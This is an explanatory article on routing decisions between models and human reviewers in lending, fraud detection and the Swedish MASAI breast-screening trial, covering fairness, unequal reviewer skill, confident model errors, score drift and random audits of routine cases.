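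Assigning cases to analysts by their measured accuracy doesn't correct for selective labels, which arise because lenders observe repayment only on the loans they approve. If developers measure accuracy only on those loans, an analyst who refuses every doubtful applicant will look excellent, and the software will send her more applications.

Routing can also change which groups bear the errors. Mozannar and Sontag simulated reviewers of tweets that might contain hate speech. Working alone, the model wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 23 percentage points, compared with three points for the simulated reviewer. When the researchers trained the two parts separately and combined them, the gap grew to 45 points. Checking the model and the reviewer one at a time would not have revealed this, so an institution should measure errors by group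 after routing.

### Limited hours and unequal skill

A lender that can review only 500 files should rank all its files by expected saving, which is the expected loss from the model's decision minus both the expected loss from the reviewer's decision and the cost of the review. It should then send reviewers the top 500, or fewer if fewer than 500 have a positive expected saving. Ranking by uncertainty gives the same list only if reviewers are equally good at judging every file.

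Reviewers of unequal skill complicate the choice. Suppose two analysts can each take one more file today, and these are their chances of deciding it correctly:

| | Disputed lawsuit | Missing payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 95% |
| Ben | 60% | 90% |

Two analysts, Ana and Ben, have a payslip file and a lawsuit file to review. Ana is better at both, but her advantage is much larger on the lawsuit. If the payslip file comes up first, software that picks the best available analyst will give it to Ana and leave the lawsuit to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions out of two. Swapping the files raises that to 1.80. The software therefore has to assign a whole batch at once.

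Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a system that assigns each application to either an analyst or a model. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent. Another estimates whether a particular analyst will judge it correctly. This second model can be trained on data in which only one analyst judged each case, whereas many earlier methods for teams required every analyst to judge every training case. A solver then divides each batch among the analysts and the fraud model without exceeding anyone's daily limit.

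The researchers tested the system on fraud alerts from a million synthetic bank-account applications. The applications were modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts had each judged 2,900 past alerts. The test gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the new alerts. In one of six scenarios, a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as about a seventeenth of that. The weighted errors per 100 alerts came to 4.58 when the model decided alone, 4.0 when software assigned the alerts at random, and 3.63 under an older method that picks the best analyst with time left. The new system reduced the total to 3.40.

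The researchers report an average reduction of 8.4% across scenarios. Compared with random sharing, the saving ranged from about 1% to 19%. The smallest saving, which could be due to chance, came in a scenario where false alarms cost very little and the software couldn't predict which analysts would be right. A bank should therefore check that it can predict its analysts' mistakes before it pays for an elaborate routing system.

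The simulated analysts are the main weakness of this evidence. Their errors followed a formula based on each application's features, and real analysts' errors may be harder to predict. Mozannar and Sontag also relied mostly on simulated experts, and Madras and his co-authors relied on partly synthetic data.

Newer research addresses some of the practical obstacles, though mainly as problems of method. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 technique that handles missing reviewer decisions and controls each reviewer's workload. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) looks for alternatives to treating each reviewer as an extra answer, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a pool of reviewers that changes over time.

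### A trial in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested routing with real reviewers in breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A person still made every decision, and the score determined only how many radiologists read each examination.

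*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result, a count of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years.

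| | Routing by score | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

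The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore gives good evidence that cutting the second reading for most women did not make screening much worse, and weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

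The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening and interval cancers together total 420 in one group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of women with cancer. The 65 extra cases may be cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found in the next round, cancers that would never have caused harm, or the result of chance. Finding the first kind early could help patients a great deal. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the ducts, which makes it less likely that many of the extra cancers were harmless, but only longer follow-up can settle the question.

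MASAI tested more than routing. Radiologists in the group with the software saw the risk score, and when it was 8 or higher, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. Routing accounts for the saved work, but removing a second reader can't by itself reveal more cancers, so the scores and marks probably explain the extra cancers found. A hospital that copied only the routing shouldn't expect the same result.

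The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues conclude that leaving the final decision to radiologists helped keep false alarms down.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A deferral rule based on uncertainty can't catch an error the model makes with confidence. If a forged payslip leads the model to estimate an applicant's default risk at 1%, the lender will approve the loan without anyone reviewing the file. Learning to defer helps only if past records show that reviewers do better than the model on files of that kind.

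*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* measured this problem in Norwegian screening data for the version of Transpara used in MASAI. That version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, so a second reader would not have caught them all. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers.

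Routing also changes what reviewers see. An analyst who handles only doubtful files may forget what an ordinary one looks like, or come to expect trouble in all of them. In MASAI, radiologists saw the score so that it would shape their expectations, making them slower to suspect cancer in low-risk examinations and quicker to suspect it in high-risk ones. This helps when the score is right but makes a misreading more likely when it is wrong.

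Unequal caseloads also distort performance reviews. If software assigns the hardest files to the best analyst, she may end the year with more errors than a weaker colleague who got easy ones. Alves and colleagues warn that this could damage the careers of the people the system relies on most.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change after developers have fitted the rule. If experienced staff leave and the error rate on deferred files rises from 30% to 45%, a rule that used to reduce errors will add them, even with the same model and applicants. Reviewers can improve too. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI, in which detection was 20% higher with the software. In the full trial, it was 29% higher. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software better, though the increase could also be due to chance.

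Drift in a model's scores can change how many cases people have to review. Transpara's makers had set it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received one. If 10% had, radiologists would have had about 1,500 more second readings to do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem with Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. When researchers ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the cases differed from the earlier data.

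### Random checks of routine cases

Giving reviewers a random sample of the files the model would have decided alone remedies most of these problems. If the lender reserves 50 of its 500 monthly reviews for this sample, and drops the 50 deferred files where review is expected to prevent the fewest errors, the better team misses at most five of the 50 errors it would otherwise remove.

In return, it gets 600 checks a year of cases it would otherwise never examine. If reviewers find no errors in 600 files, the true error rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%, because dividing three by the size of an error-free sample gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. A rate close to 0.5% could still mean nearly 50 errors a month among the 9,500 routine files, so a clean sample is reassuring but doesn't rule out errors.

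The lender can learn more by having analysts review a larger share of confident refusals, since refused applicants have no loan repayments that would show whether the model was wrong. If the model makes 2,500 confident refusals a month and analysts check 25, each wrong refusal they find represents about 100 among the 2,500. Analysts can recognise some mistakes from the file, such as a credit record that belongs to somebody else, but the lender could detect others only through a random lending trial.

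The sample also supplies data for the deferral rule. If analysts never see routine files, developers can't learn whether analysts would do better than the model on some of them, and the rule will keep sending analysts the same kinds of case. Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. Managers could then compare analysts fairly, and developers could retrain the system as analysts' behaviour changes.

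Files chosen for routine checks should arrive unmarked in the ordinary queue, since an analyst may pay less attention to a file if she knows it is a routine check. She should also record her decision before she sees the model's.
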